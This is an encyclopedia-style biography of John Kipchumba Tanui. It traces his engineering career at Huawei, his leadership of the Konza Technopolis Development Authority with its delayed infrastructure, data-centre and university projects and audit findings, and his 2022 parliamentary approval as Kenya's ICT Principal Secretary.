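# John Kipchumba Tanui: from Konza Technopolis to Kenya's ICT Principal Secretary

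## Engineering training and career at Huawei, to 2015

John Kipchumba Tanui is a Kenyan engineer and manager who heads the State Department for ICT and Digital Economy, one of two departments in Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy. He became its Principal Secretary in December 2022 and still held the post on 13 October 2026, when the ministry issued a press release about his call for closer ties between industry and colleges. Before his appointment, he spent more than a decade at Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and over seven years running the state authority that is building Konza Technopolis, a planned technology city south-east of Nairobi.

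### How a Kenyan ministry fits together

The political head of each Kenyan ministry is a Cabinet Secretary, equivalent to a minister in other countries. Below the Cabinet Secretary are state departments, each with its own budget and a Principal Secretary, the senior official who runs it. This arrangement comes from Article 155 of the constitution, which is reproduced in a judgment about the 2022 appointments (Kenya Law, 2022). The President nominates each Principal Secretary from people recommended by the Public Service Commission and appoints them with the National Assembly's approval.

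A Principal Secretary is also the department's accounting officer, who answers for how it spends public money. On the day Kenya's National Assembly approved Tanui and 50 others, the majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, told them they "must be accountable to Kenyans and this House", according to *The Hansard* (2022).

In 2026 the Cabinet Secretary above Tanui was William Kabogo, whom Nyarangi quoted in *Kabogo* on the slow digitisation of government services. Stephen Isaboke ran the ministry's other department, Broadcasting and Telecommunications, as Njaaga reported in *Data theft equals property theft, PS Isaboke warns marketers*. This division is a little surprising, because telecommunications policy is the subject closest to Tanui's years at Huawei, yet it belongs to Isaboke's department, at least on the list of duties in the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy's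 *Top Management*.

The Konza Technopolis Development Authority (KoTDA) is a state corporation, a public body with its own board and chief executive that works under a ministry's oversight. The board and the ministry both take part in choosing the chief executive. In 2015 the board sent three names to the Cabinet Secretary for ICT, Fred Matiang'i, who picked Tanui, according to The Standard's *Matiangi names new Konza authority CEO*.

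### Degrees and registration

Tanui holds a Bachelor of Technology in electrical and communication engineering from Moi University and an MBA in international business from the University of Nairobi. His official biography from the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy and Business Daily's 2015 article *Matiang'i picks ex-Huawei boss to head Konza city* both list these degrees and universities.

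Neither account gives a year of graduation. ITWeb's *Huawei appoints new CEO for Kenya office*, an undated Huawei press release, announced Tanui's promotion to deputy chief executive and credited him with both degrees. It also introduced Wind Li as the new head of the Nairobi office, a post Li took up in 2012, so Tanui had the MBA by then. He presumably earned the first degree before he joined Huawei, around the turn of the century, though no published biography confirms the order.

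It is unclear whether Tanui has finished his doctorate. In 2022 he was working on a PhD in global business management at the University of Nairobi, according to *Eng. John Tanui*, a speaker's biography on a Kenyan government conference site. The ministry later used the same words, "currently pursuing", on an undated page. A better clue is the cover page of a budget presentation, Tanui (2025), in *Energy, Infrastructure and ICT Sector Report for the Medium-Term Expenditure Framework*, which calls him "Eng." and not "Dr". Kenyan officials tend to use their academic titles. The ministry, for example, gave Tanui's former colleague Edward Kisiang'ani both "Prof." and "PhD" in a single line. The doctorate was therefore probably unfinished in November 2025, and no announcement of a completed degree has turned up, but a title on a slide is weak evidence.

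"Eng." refers to a professional status separate from the degree. The Engineers Board of Kenya, the statutory regulator, keeps the register of engineers. A recognised engineering degree makes a person eligible for its entry class, graduate engineer. To enter the class above, professional engineer, a graduate also needs several years of practice and a pass in an assessment. People do not always make the distinction clear, though Moi University does in a staff profile that describes a lecturer as a "registered graduate Engineer".

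Huawei called Tanui "a registered engineer" in 2012 and the ministry does the same, but neither gives the class or year of his registration. The ministry's biography also lists him as a member of the Institution of Engineers of Kenya (MIEK), a professional society that does not license engineers.

### Three posts at Huawei

Huawei sells network equipment to mobile operators and also earns money from installing and maintaining it. In his known jobs there, Tanui moved from products to services, and from technical work towards general management.

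The most junior of them was wireless product manager for 13 countries in East and Central Africa. At a telecoms supplier, "wireless" means the radio part of a mobile network, the base stations and antennas that connect to people's phones. A product manager typically looks after one such line of equipment across many customers, matching it to each operator's needs and supporting the sales teams. The post appears only in the 2022 conference biography, which doesn't name the 13 countries or give the dates when Tanui covered them.

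Tanui was also director of the Technical Service Department at Huawei Kenya, where he was responsible for the department's "assets, revenue, costs and profit" (*Eng. John Tanui*). Those are the responsibilities of someone running a business unit, not just supervising engineers. He may have held this post at the same time as the product manager's job, since the biography mentions both in one sentence with nothing to separate them in time. The directorship is usually placed later because the biography works backwards from Konza.

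In 2012 Huawei promoted Tanui to deputy chief executive of the Kenya office and vice president for delivery and service, covering Kenya, Tanzania, Somalia and Djibouti. According to TechMoran's *CEO Weekends*, a 2015 report on his move to Konza, the job included project management, procurement, supply chain, contract management, service sales, network integration and managed services.

In a typical contract, service sales staff win the work, procurement and supply chain staff get the equipment into the country, and project managers oversee its installation. Network integration means making the new equipment work with the operator's existing equipment, which often comes from a rival supplier. Under a managed services contract, the operator then pays Huawei to run the network day to day. Tanui's division was thus responsible for almost everything after a customer had agreed to buy.

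The "turnkey projects" in Tanui's biographies were also part of this work. In a turnkey project, one contractor designs and builds the whole system and hands it over ready for use. The Konza Technopolis Development Authority (2015) cited his experience of such projects when it announced his appointment, and added that he had risen through the ranks at Huawei to manage more than 120 staff working around the clock. Those hours would be normal for a team that keeps live networks running. The authority did not specify whether the 120 worked only in Kenya or across all four countries.

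The same announcement credits Tanui with experience of public-private partnerships, in which private investors pay for part of a public project and earn their money back over time. This credential mattered most for Konza, since the government meant to finance the city that way, but it is also the least supported. The published descriptions of the Huawei jobs mention no such partnership and name no customer, network or contract. Most of them come from organisations that employed Tanui, and Huawei and the Konza authority were both announcing an appointment at the time. The descriptions are good evidence for job titles and areas of responsibility, but they contain nothing an outsider could check about how well Tanui did the jobs.

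Huawei presented Tanui's promotion to deputy chief executive as part of a policy of advancing local staff, and said in 2012 that about 70 per cent of its workforce was local. But Chinese managers ran the Nairobi office throughout his time as deputy, first Wind Li and then, from February 2014, Dean Yu. When Huawei appointed its first non-Chinese chief executive in the region, it chose Radoslow Kedzia, a graduate of the Warsaw University of Technology, to run Uganda, according to HumanIPO's *Huawei appoints first non Chinese CEO in East Southern Africa*. Deputy chief executive was therefore close to the highest post a Kenyan could reach at the company in those years.

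Tanui got some public notice at about the same time. According to the ministry's biography, he ranked tenth in the 2012 "Top 40 under 40" of Business Daily, a Nairobi newspaper that had held its first awards for men under 40 the year before. *Top 40 Men Under 40 2014* (2014), from the same newspaper, describes the yearly selection as a list of "men to watch" and justifies its choices by what the men had done in the preceding 12 months. If the editors worked the same way in 2012, his promotion at Huawei may well have put Tanui on the list.

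### When did Tanui join Huawei?

No published biography gives a starting date, and the lengths of service they list are hard to reconcile. The ministry credits Tanui with over 15 years at Huawei and over seven at Konza, a total of at least 22, but its next sentence gives him "over 17 years" in the ICT industry and international business management. The figures are technically compatible, but "over 17" would be an unusual way to describe 22 years of experience.

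Each figure implies a latest possible starting date. The 15 years are counted back from 1 April 2015, when Tanui began at Konza.

| Source | Figure | Latest start it allows |
|---|---|---|
| ITWeb, 2012 | more than 10 years at Huawei | 2002 |
| *Eng. John Tanui*, 2022 | more than 21 years in the technology sector | 2001 |
| Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, after the 2022 appointment | over 15 years at Huawei | early 2000 |
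| The same biography | over 17 years in the industry | about 2005 |

The last row is inconsistent with the others, because Tanui cannot have entered the industry as late as 2005 if Huawei already credited him with more than ten years of service in 2012. The ministry probably reused a CV from about 2018, when someone who started in 2000 or 2001 would have passed 17 years, and updated only the opening lines. The ministry also lists him as a current member of two councils, while the conference biography, written when he was at Konza, already describes those roles as past.

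The three other figures are compatible. Tanui joined Huawei by 2002, according to the company's own count, which is the best evidence because the employer supplied it at the time. If the ministry's figure of 15 years is right, he joined by early 2000. The exact year is uncertain, but his Huawei career lasted at least 12 years and perhaps a little over 15.

Tanui may have worked for another employer before Huawei. Announcing the Konza appointment, Matiang'i said that Tanui had worked for "many organisations" as an engineer, project manager and product manager. Business Daily and Kangethe's *Kipchumba Tanui appointed KoTDA boss* both carried the remark, but neither names any organisation besides Huawei, and at least one of the three roles, product manager, matches a post Tanui held there. The Cabinet Secretary may have been speaking loosely. The ministry's biography also mentions work in several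 African countries and in China, without dates, but postings within Huawei would account for all of it.

### Engineering and university councils

Alongside his paid jobs, Tanui sat on the council of the Institution of Engineers of Kenya, where he chaired the committee on industrialisation, environment and quality assurance and belonged to another on advocacy, publicity and the institution's journal. He was a member of the governing council of Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology, which the official biographies misname, and vice chairman of the governing council of the Technical University of Kenya. He also served on the advisory council of the Presidential Digital Talent Programme, a government internship scheme for ICT graduates.

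These posts can be dated only roughly. The engineers' council and Jomo Kenyatta posts had ended by the time of the 2022 conference. The ministry's biography describes the Technical University and Digital Talent posts as past and the other two as current, so if the text does date from about 2018, the first two had ended by then. The Konza Technopolis Development Authority mentioned none of the four when it introduced Tanui as its new chief executive in February 2015. This suggests that they mostly began during his Konza years, but the announcement also left out his degrees, so the omission is weak evidence.

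According to the conference biography, in 2022 Tanui chaired Uzalendo, a high school in Baringo county for talented students from disadvantaged backgrounds, and sat on the boards of several other high schools. He also chaired a dairy processing factory in Uasin Gishu county and advised some small businesses.

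## Chief executive of the Konza technology city authority, 2015 to 2022

When Tanui took over the Konza authority in April 2015, Konza had a master plan, about 5,000 acres of former ranch land and no finished buildings. The government expected to complete the first phase in 2018. Work on that phase was still under way when he left in late 2022, and the Italian contractor handed over the basic infrastructure only in October 2025, according to the Embassy of Italy in Nairobi's *Kenya, Italy in the Konza Technology City project* (2025).

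### The plan for the city

The government proposed Konza in 2008 as a flagship of Vision 2030, which aims to turn Kenya into an industrialised, middle-income country. The city was supposed to attract knowledge-based work in software, research, and business process outsourcing (office work, such as call handling, done for clients elsewhere). A university and research centres would train people, and firms would set up next to them. The full plan was for more than 200,000 residents, according to *ICM Group* (2018), a notice from SACE, Italy's export credit agency. The first phase covers only 400 acres.

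Private investors were to build most of this. Business Daily reported in 2015 that the state would provide the land and legal backing, approve architectural plans, and build the primary infrastructure leading to and within the site. Investors would pay no income tax for their first ten years. The state had to build its infrastructure first, because a company with a plot at Konza could not open an office there without a road, water, sewers and electricity.

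KoTDA was responsible for that first step. The government created the authority on 28 March 2012 through Legal Notice 23, an order under the State Corporations Act. According to the 2019/20 *Report of the Auditor-General on Konza Technopolis Development Authority*, which contains both KoTDA's own annual report and the auditor's findings, the authority plans the area, develops its infrastructure, regulates approved activities there and deals with the neighbouring counties of Machakos, Makueni and Kajiado. In 2020 it was seeking an Act of its own, presumably because a government can revoke an order more easily than it can repeal a statute.

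Under the 2012 order, the Cabinet Secretary for the Treasury and the Principal Secretary for ICT have seats on KoTDA's board. Tanui ran the organisation day to day, but he depended on the Treasury for money and on the ministry for policy.

### Appointment and targets

Matiang'i announced Tanui's appointment on 26 February 2015. The Konza Technopolis Development Authority said its board had recommended him unanimously. Business Daily called him the authority's first chief executive, although Catherine Adeya-Weya had led it for two years as acting chief executive until her term ended that January. She did not apply for the permanent job.

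Matiang'i said the appointment would help "finalise the remaining work within the set deadlines", The Standard reported, but nearly all the work remained. Contractors had started on roads and an electricity network after Parliament raised the project's allocation to Sh900 million, but the main infrastructure did not yet have a contractor. The published targets were to finish the first phase in 2018 and create more than 17,000 jobs. Matiang'i spoke of more than 16,000 jobs within five to six years, according to Kangethe.

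Sources give different values for the third target, a contribution of about 2 per cent of GDP. KoTDA's announcement puts it at Sh3 billion, Kangethe at no less than Sh10 billion, and Business Daily at $1 billion, or Sh90 billion. The Sh3 billion figure is almost certainly a mistake, because it implies that Kenya's whole economy was worth Sh150 billion, less than four times the price of Konza's first infrastructure contract. Sh90 billion implies an economy of Sh4.5 trillion, which is about the right size for the time. Later reports also support the Sh90 billion figure. Engineering News gave $950 million in 2017, and Khusoko, a business news site, gave Sh90 billion in 2019.

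### The Italian infrastructure contract

Tanui spent his first two years with no main contract and little money. KoTDA's development budget was Sh810 million in the 2015/16 financial year, Sh774 million in 2016/17 and Sh283 million in 2017/18. Of that total, Sh635 million was for a consortium of consultants led by the American firm Tetra Tech, more than twice the amount for access roads. The budget rose to Sh12.4 billion in 2018/19, after foreign loans arrived.

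The largest loan paid for what planners call horizontal infrastructure, the networks that buildings connect to. In July 2017 the government gave the contract, worth about $391 million or Sh40 billion, to Impresa Costruzioni Maltauro (ICM), an Italian construction group. ICM was to build 40 km of streets with water, sewerage and power lines, a plant to treat wastewater for reuse, a police and fire station, a transit hub and a waste facility. It beat three other companies, Central Electrical International, China CAMC and Zhongmei Gibb, according to Pulse Live's *Shady Italian firm wins multi-billion contract to build Kenya’s first smart city*. The article also mentions a 2014 investigation by Milan prosecutors into the rigging of an Expo tender, a matter separate from Konza.

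ICM had to design and build the works, much like the turnkey projects Tanui knew from Huawei, but it also had to arrange the finance. The Italian bank UniCredit lent €370 million to Kenya's Treasury. SACE guaranteed the loan, which protected the bank if Kenya failed to repay. A separate $58 million bond covered the down payment to ICM.

Kenyan taxpayers must therefore repay the debt. The state took out an ordinary loan, as it did for the data centre and the university, instead of using the public-private partnership first planned.

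The loan also delayed the start. When ICM won the contract, Tanui said, "Construction starts in July" (Concrete Trends, 2017). Some smaller works, including an access road and a sewer system, were under way by that August, according to Oxford Business Group's *Kenya awards major contract for construction of core infrastructure for smart city* (2017). But ICM did not get its notice to begin until 3 August 2018, more than a year after the date Tanui gave. The Konza Technopolis Development Authority (2018) said that works had started after the government approved the financing and would finish by 2021.

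By June 2020 the completion date was February 2022, and ICM had done 35 per cent of the work although more than half of the time had passed. KoTDA's annual report for that year shows that excavation for the streets was nearly complete, but ICM had refilled only a quarter to a third of what it had dug, and the tunnels for the utility lines were less than half built.

### Huawei and the data centre

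The second big project was a national data centre with "smart city" systems, such as traffic management, public-safety equipment and a high-speed network. The centre would store data for government bodies and rent space to companies. The ICT ministry and Huawei conceived the project in 2017, according to Nation's *China gives Kenya Sh67.5bn for Konza, expressway projects*. They signed the commercial contract that year, on 26 June according to KoTDA, or on 22 June according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.225 billion government concessional loan*, an entry in a database of Chinese development finance.

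KoTDA was not a party to that contract. IASP's *National Data Centre at Konza Technopolis nears completion* explains that KoTDA became the implementing agency, with Huawei as contractor. KoTDA's annual report describes the finance as a government-to-government partnership with China, and AidData's account mentions no competing bidders. Huawei therefore seems to have got the work through an agreement between governments rather than an open tender like the one ICM won.

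In April 2019, almost two years after the Huawei contract, President Uhuru Kenyatta witnessed the signing in Beijing of a Sh17.5 billion loan deal for the project, The Star (2019) reported. The Export-Import Bank of China, a state bank, charged 2 per cent interest over 19.5 years, with no repayments for the first seven. Kenya had to spend the loan on the Huawei contract.

Tanui had left Huawei more than two years before the ministry signed. The accounts of the deal do not mention him helping to choose the contractor, and the Auditor-General did not raise his former job as a concern in the 2019/20 report.

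Huawei finished a temporary data centre in shipping containers in 2020. One of its first uses was a call centre at Kenyatta National Hospital, which KoTDA set up to give psychological support to health workers during the Covid-19 pandemic. The permanent building took much longer. Kenya had drawn only about half of the Chinese loan by 30 June 2022, when the whole project was due to end.

### A university with South Korean money

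The Kenya Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, a graduate university modelled on South Korea's KAIST, was the main tenant that KoTDA hoped would attract others. Talks with the Koreans began in 2015, according to Techweez (2016). In 2017 the Export-Import Bank of Korea agreed to lend about $94.7 million for the university, according to WeeTracker's *South Korea To Build USD 100 Mn Worth University In Kenya* (2019).

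Tanui was again too hopeful about the dates. Apparently in 2017, he said in IASP's *Konza Technopolis attracts international funding* that "the technopolis project is on course" and put the combined Kenyan and Korean funding at Sh13.6 billion. KoTDA expected construction to begin by the end of that year. In February 2019 the plan was still to open the campus within three years (CCE Online News, 2019), but the architects were still designing it in June 2020. Kenya's Ministry of Education ran the project with the Korean government, so Tanui was not solely responsible for it.

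### What existed when Tanui left

The nearest progress figures before and after his departure are for June 2021, in *ICT ministry in a spot over Sh12b foreign loans* (Sunday, 2022), and June 2023, in *Sustainability, the Focus of Konza’s Inaugural ESG Report* (Sakwa, 2023).

| Project | Cost | Planned finish | Last known state before he left | Next known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, water, sewers and power | $391 million | 2021, later February 2022 | 60% built, June 2021 | handed over, October 2025 |
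| Data centre and smart-city systems | Sh17.5 billion | June 2022 | temporary centre ready; about half the loan drawn, June 2022 | smart-city facilities 55% built, June 2023 |
| University | about $94.7 million in loans | 2022 | in design, June 2020 | 17.58% built, June 2023 |

KoTDA had its own headquarters in the Konza Complex, the city's first building. Builders began the complex in March 2016 and finished its office block four years later, at a cost of Sh1.9 billion. A conference centre beside it was 59 per cent complete in June 2023, and KoTDA had postponed a planned hotel to a later phase.

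Investors showed interest despite the state of the roads. KoTDA divided the first phase into 134 plots, received over a hundred expressions of interest and had cleared 39 plots for investment by June 2020. Three years later, investors had taken up more than 80 per cent of the first phase, according to Sakwa. That figure probably refers to allocated plots, not buildings, because few investors could build before the streets and sewers were ready.

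Konza was therefore far from meeting the 2015 targets. The first phase was supposed to have 30,000 residents and about 24,000 workers, but KoTDA itself employed only 63 people in March 2021. Construction gave others temporary work. There is no sign that the project created anything close to 17,000 lasting jobs, let alone contributed 2 per cent of GDP.

### Audit findings

In a report dated January 2022, the Auditor-General, Nancy Gathungu, gave KoTDA's 2019/20 accounts a clean opinion, meaning she found that they fairly presented its finances. She also found no evidence that the authority had used public money unlawfully or ineffectively, but she raised two problems.

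One was a payment of Sh277 million to Tetra Tech in 2018/19. The auditors found no documents setting out the timetable or output of each part of the consultancy, so they could not tell whether the public had received value for money. KoTDA replied that it had given the auditors the documents, and that the consultants' work included the master plan and the development guidelines then in use. It marked the matter "resolved", but Gathungu wrote that management had not resolved it. The master plan shows that the consultants produced something, but not what each payment bought. The contract dated from 2014, before Tanui became chief executive, but he was responsible for the payment and the records.

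KoTDA was also short of staff, having filled only a third of its 187 approved posts. Gathungu warned that the authority might not be able to carry out its mandate, and that it had too few people to keep financial duties separate, a basic protection against error and fraud.

Her audit for 2020/21 was more serious, although she addressed it to the ICT ministry, not KoTDA. The ministry had paid contractors Sh12.5 billion from foreign loans and could support the payments only with photocopies. About Sh11.8 billion of this was for Konza, with Sh9.2 billion going to the infrastructure and Sh2.6 billion to the data centre. Gathungu said she could not confirm the "propriety" of the payments, as Sunday reported. Officials replied that they had sent the originals to the lenders. That is plausible for such loans, and missing originals are not evidence of theft, but the ministry should have been able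 to get certified copies.

### Why the first phase ran late

Konza's management has blamed the delays on funding, while the people who conceived the project blame how it was handled, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya gets Ksh.31B loan from Korea to finance Konza City project*. The budgets mostly support management's explanation. No chief executive could have built Sh40 billion of infrastructure by 2018 with Sh1.9 billion over three years, and that target was out of reach well before ICM started work.

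KoTDA remained short of money after the loans arrived. In 2019/20 the Treasury withheld half of its annual development grant and cut the infrastructure budget, which left the authority with unpaid bills and penalties. Heavy rain slowed work on the site in the second half of 2019. The pandemic then restricted travel in and out of Nairobi and delayed contractors and consultants, some of them from abroad. In his report for that year, Tanui mentioned the missing Treasury money but still wrote that KoTDA had "achieved great milestone".

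Land is a less convincing explanation, because KoTDA already held the 5,000 acres. The neighbouring counties suspended new development permits around the city, according to an undated Techweez summary, but that affected the surrounding land, not the plots inside.

Tanui had more control over the authority's own capacity. In 2019/20 the Treasury released nearly Sh450 million for KoTDA's running costs and KoTDA spent Sh290 million, so lack of cash does not fully explain the empty posts. Staff numbers did rise from 29 to 59 that year, and KoTDA blamed the pandemic for delaying other recruits. Its own list of risks included relying too much on outside consultants and failing to dispose of plots efficiently, both management matters. Tanui can also fairly be criticised for giving the public a starting date for the ICM works before the loan was in place. The date was wrong by a year.

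### Succession

John Paul Okwiri, who had been KoTDA's procurement manager under Tanui, became acting chief executive in about November 2022, and the board confirmed him on 7 September 2023. In its announcement, the Konza Technopolis Development Authority (2023) credited Okwiri with the "successful delivery" of the first-phase infrastructure, but ICM did not hand it over until two years later.

As Principal Secretary for ICT, Tanui took the seat on the authority's board that comes with the office. The *Report of the Auditor-General on Konza Technopolis Development Authority* for 2023/24 lists him among the directors to whom Okwiri answered.

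## Nomination and appointment as Principal Secretary, 2022

President William Ruto nominated Tanui, then chief executive at Konza, as Principal Secretary on 2 November 2022. A committee of the National Assembly heard him on 30 November, the House approved him the next day, and he took office on 2 December. He was one of 51 people Ruto nominated at once, and almost all the argument that month was about the list as a whole.

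### The route to the post

The Public Service Commission advertises for Principal Secretaries, shortlists and interviews applicants, and recommends candidates to the President under Article 155. Cabinet Secretaries do not go through this process. The commission shortlisted 477 candidates in 2022, according to the petitioners in *Law Society of Kenya & 2 others v Attorney General* (2022), published by Kenya Law. By that count, about one in nine was nominated.

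The *Public Appointments (Parliamentary Approval) Act* (2011) governs the National Assembly's role in the appointment. The President notifies the Clerk of the House in writing, and the Clerk invites the relevant committee to hold a hearing. The committee must give the public at least seven days' notice. Before the hearing, anyone may send the Clerk sworn evidence that a candidate is unsuitable. The hearing covers the candidate's education, professional experience, integrity and background.

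The committee has 28 days from the President's notice to report to the House. If the House rejects a nominee, the President may send another name. If the House neither approves nor rejects the nominee in time, the nominee is legally considered approved.

Tanui's appointment required the National Assembly's approval, but the President can dismiss him without it, because the wording of Article 132 requires approval only for appointing a Principal Secretary. He would still have some recourse, because the courts treat the post as public-service employment. When an earlier Principal Secretary, Lilian Omollo, contested her suspension, the Employment and Labour Relations Court decided the case.

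### Reaction in the ICT sector

Two days after the nomination, Mwendwa Kivuva welcomed the choice on the mailing list of KICTANet, a network of people who work on Kenyan ICT policy (Kivuva, 2022, *Congratulations Eng John Tanui on nomination as PS ICT*). Kivuva recalled that Tanui and his team had shown members of the network around Konza, and wrote that Tanui "understands the ICT challenges and needs of the industry".

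In a reply archived by KICTANet, Barrack Otieno wrote that Tanui had always been ready to answer questions on the list. Khimulu (2022), a lawyer specialising in cybersecurity, was pleased to see someone from the industry nominated and hoped he would give her field priority. People congratulating a nominee are unlikely to criticise Konza's delays, but their messages show that some of those Tanui would regulate and fund already knew him and found him approachable.

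### Petitions against the whole list

The Law Society of Kenya, a surgeon named Magare Gikenyi and a third petitioner, Fredrick Bikeri, asked the Employment and Labour Relations Court to throw out the list and order Ruto to draw up another. They objected to its composition:

- Only 11 of the 51 nominees were women. The constitution sets a limit of two-thirds for either gender, which for a list of this size means at least 17 women.
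- Thirteen nominees came from the Kalenjin community and another 13 from the Central Kenya region, together just over half the list. The petitioners said this was at the expense of the other 40 communities.
- The list did not take account of young people or people with disabilities, although the commission had shortlisted 426 other candidates.

Tanui was one of the case's 51 "interested parties", the people whose appointments were at stake. The court's summary of the petitions contains no complaint about his qualifications or conduct.

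The High Court stopped the vetting after the Law Society's challenge, as Ben-Hur (2022) reported in *PS nominees to be sworn-in after House adopts vetting report*. On 29 November Justice Nduma Nderi of the employment court allowed it to continue. The government's lawyers had argued that his court had no jurisdiction because the appointment of a Principal Secretary was not a labour dispute. Nderi disagreed, reasoning that Principal Secretaries answer an advertisement and sit an interview, which makes their selection a form of recruitment.

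But Nderi struck out the petitions because they had come too early. The 2011 statute requires the National Assembly to consider how the President chose a nominee, whether the choice meets constitutional requirements, and whether the person is suitable. He read this as a duty to check the list for diversity, and held that a court could step in only once the Assembly had finished. He did not rule on whether the list was lawful.

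His reading was hard to apply because the House had divided the nominees among its committees by subject. The justice committee vetted one person and the defence committee four. No committee vetted all 51, and a list can be unbalanced even if everyone on it is well qualified. The majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, told the House that the list did take account of gender, ethnic diversity, youth and disability, and that the committees had referred to the Public Service Commission's report.

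### The hearing and the vote

Tanui and Edward Kisiang'ani, the nominee for Broadcasting and Telecommunications, appeared before the Committee on Communication, Information and Innovation on 30 November, the day after the ruling. Its chairman, John Kiarie, told the House that the committee was satisfied with the procedure and found both men fit for office. The full title of the committee's report, catalogued under *Report on the Approval Hearings of Prof. Edward Kisiang'ani* (2022), gives Tanui the letters MBS, so he was already a Moran of the Order of the Burning Spear, a state honour.

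The statute also requires every nominee to complete a questionnaire, and a false answer is an offence. Nominees must give their full employment record, net worth and sources of income. They must also disclose any benefits still due from earlier employers and any possible conflicts of interest, and explain how they would resolve those conflicts. These disclosures mattered in Tanui's case because his former employer, Huawei, was the contractor for Konza's data centre, and the department he was about to run oversaw the authority he was leaving.

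The committee's vice-chairman, Alfa Miruka, told the House that members had "keenly looked at the documents" and that he had no objection. The committee was more cautious in 2025, when Stephen Isaboke was nominated to succeed Kisiang'ani. According to allAfrica's *Re-Assign Isaboke to Avert Conflict Due to Gotv-Kenya Links*, it backed him on condition that Ruto move him to another department, because of claims that he part-owned the pay-television company GoTV Kenya. Isaboke got the broadcasting post anyway, which suggests that the President gives such conditions little weight.

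Kiarie laid the report on Tanui and Kisiang'ani before the House on the morning of 1 December (*National Assembly Hansard*, 2022, morning sitting). That afternoon he moved the motion to approve them, and Miruka seconded it. Members called for the question, and the Speaker, Moses Wetang'ula, put it to them, "there being no interest in debating the Motion" (*National Assembly Hansard*, 2022, afternoon sitting). Mzalendo, a site that tracks Kenya's Parliament, lists the motion as passed in *Taking into consideration the findings of the Departmental Committee on Communication* (2022). By the end of the day the House had approved all 51 nominees.

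### Was the vetting too hasty?

The minority leader, Opiyo Wandayi, had asked the Speaker to move the nominees to the end of the afternoon's business so that members could read the committees' reports. He said the reports were voluminous and many had not yet reached members' desks. "We are not a conveyor belt," said Junet Mohamed, also of the minority, who pointed out that committees had held hearings one day and reported the next.

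Ichung'wah replied that the committees had done the work, and that a government without permanent accounting officers was "dysfunctional". Another majority member, Didmus Barasa, claimed that 95 per cent of the House were fast learners who had already absorbed the reports. Wetang'ula turned down the request.

The minority had a fair point, because members had the report on Tanui for a few hours at most before they voted, and those outside Kiarie's committee had little chance to test it. But the House had few alternatives. The court had allowed the process to resume only on 29 November, and the House was about to go into recess until 14 February 2023. The Speaker had suspended statutory deadlines for the break, so without a vote or a special sitting the nominees would have waited more than ten weeks. The 28 days may also have run out already, since counted from 2 November they ended on the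 day of Tanui's hearing, though the court case or a formal extension could have moved the date.

The minority's main dispute that afternoon was over a motion to extend the sitting. It forced a count and lost by 96 votes to 19. Wandayi said the real purpose of the late sitting was to remove four members of the electoral commission, whose case was on the same agenda. The count therefore does not show how many members opposed the Principal Secretaries, or Tanui in particular.

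### Taking office, and the case that followed

The President's office invited the press to a swearing-in at 7 a.m. on 2 December. According to the Supreme Court's judgment in *Petition No. E042 of 2024*, the ceremony went ahead and the new Principal Secretaries started work immediately.

Gikenyi filed a new petition, dated 5 December, after the House had finished. In April 2023 Justice Ongaya, another judge of the employment court, struck it out as well. He held that Gikenyi should have sent his evidence to the Clerk before the hearings. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in November 2024.

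On 23 January 2026 the Supreme Court found that both courts had made a mistake. It reasoned that evidence sent to the Clerk can only contest a particular candidate's suitability, whereas Gikenyi was complaining about the balance of the whole group, so the employment court should have heard him. Gitonga (2026), in *Blow to Ruto as apex court overturns ruling on PS appointments*, called the judgment a major setback for the government.

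Its practical effect was much smaller, because the judges did not cancel any appointment or rule on whether the list had broken the constitution. They also did not send Gikenyi's petition back for a hearing, because other cases on the same question were still before the employment court. Tanui was the 24th of 56 respondents and, like most of them, took no part in the appeal. He kept his post, but more than three years after he took the oath, the courts had still not decided Gikenyi's complaint about the list.

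### What the department controls

The constitution creates the office of Principal Secretary, but the President decides by executive order what each one runs. Ruto's *Executive Order No 1 of 2022* assigned functions and institutions to each ministry and state department. According to the ICT ministry's *About the Ministry*, the order split the ministry into its two present departments in October 2022.

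The ministry's *About ICT and Digital Economy* lists ten functions for Tanui's department. The department sets national policy on ICT, data protection and the automation of government services. It also manages the national fibre-optic network, gives other ministries technical support, and promotes e-government, the software industry and the wider digital economy. According to a ministry leadership list, Eliud Owalo was Cabinet Secretary when Tanui arrived, and three senior officials in the department handled infrastructure, e-government, and security and audit.

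The department's list of institutions includes KoTDA, which builds a city, and the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, which enforces the Data Protection Act of 2019. The Act limits what organisations may do with personal information. The arrangement is slightly awkward because the department that promotes digital government services also houses the regulator that polices how such services use people's data.

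A third body in the same field, the ICT Authority, sets technical standards. It took over from the Kenya ICT Board, the Directorate of e-Government and the government's IT services department, according to its founding order (ICT Authority, 2023).

The ministry's two departments have mostly separate responsibilities. Tanui's is responsible for the state's own networks and computer systems, while the other is responsible for broadcasting and telecommunications policy. For example, a fibre cable laid by the government falls under Tanui's department, but policy for the private operators who might use it falls under the other. The official list of functions overlaps slightly, since the first one it gives Tanui's department is to develop the information and communications sector, "including Broadcasting, multimedia". That wording may be left over from before the split.

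These boundaries can change. In 2025, Ruto replaced the executive order then in force, according to People Daily's *Ruto restructures government in sweeping Executive Order* (2025). The Eastleigh Voice reported in *Ruto abolishes delivery department, creates seven new State departments* (2025) that the new order took effect on 5 June and treated the digital economy as one of several matters that cut across government, with departments sharing some of these responsibilities.

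### Answering for the money

As accounting officer, Tanui is financially accountable to the National Assembly under Article 226 of the constitution. Any official who approves unlawful spending must personally repay any resulting loss, even after leaving office.

In 2022, the majority argued for a quick vote partly because someone had to carry that responsibility. Samwel Chepkonga told the House that outgoing Principal Secretaries were only holding their posts temporarily, and that the government needed permanent ones to authorise payments.

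Kiarie's committee, which approved Tanui, also examines the department's budget. He has since appeared before the committee with the Cabinet Secretary to ask for more money, according to Radio Generation's *Parliament told Sh9.3 billion gap could stall digital superhighway projects*. Konza was among the projects short of funds. The foreign loans for the city were on the ministry's accounts while Tanui was building it, so his new post made him answerable for payments on works he had previously managed from the site.

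## Work as Principal Secretary, 2023 to December 2026

Three politicians have headed the ministry while Tanui has run his department. Eliud Owalo was Cabinet Secretary when Tanui arrived, Margaret Ndung'u followed in August 2024, and William Kabogo in January 2025. They made most of the public promises and took most of the questions in Parliament. Tanui has had longer than any of them to make the programmes work. However, he did not set all the targets, and other bodies such as the ICT Authority did much of the building.

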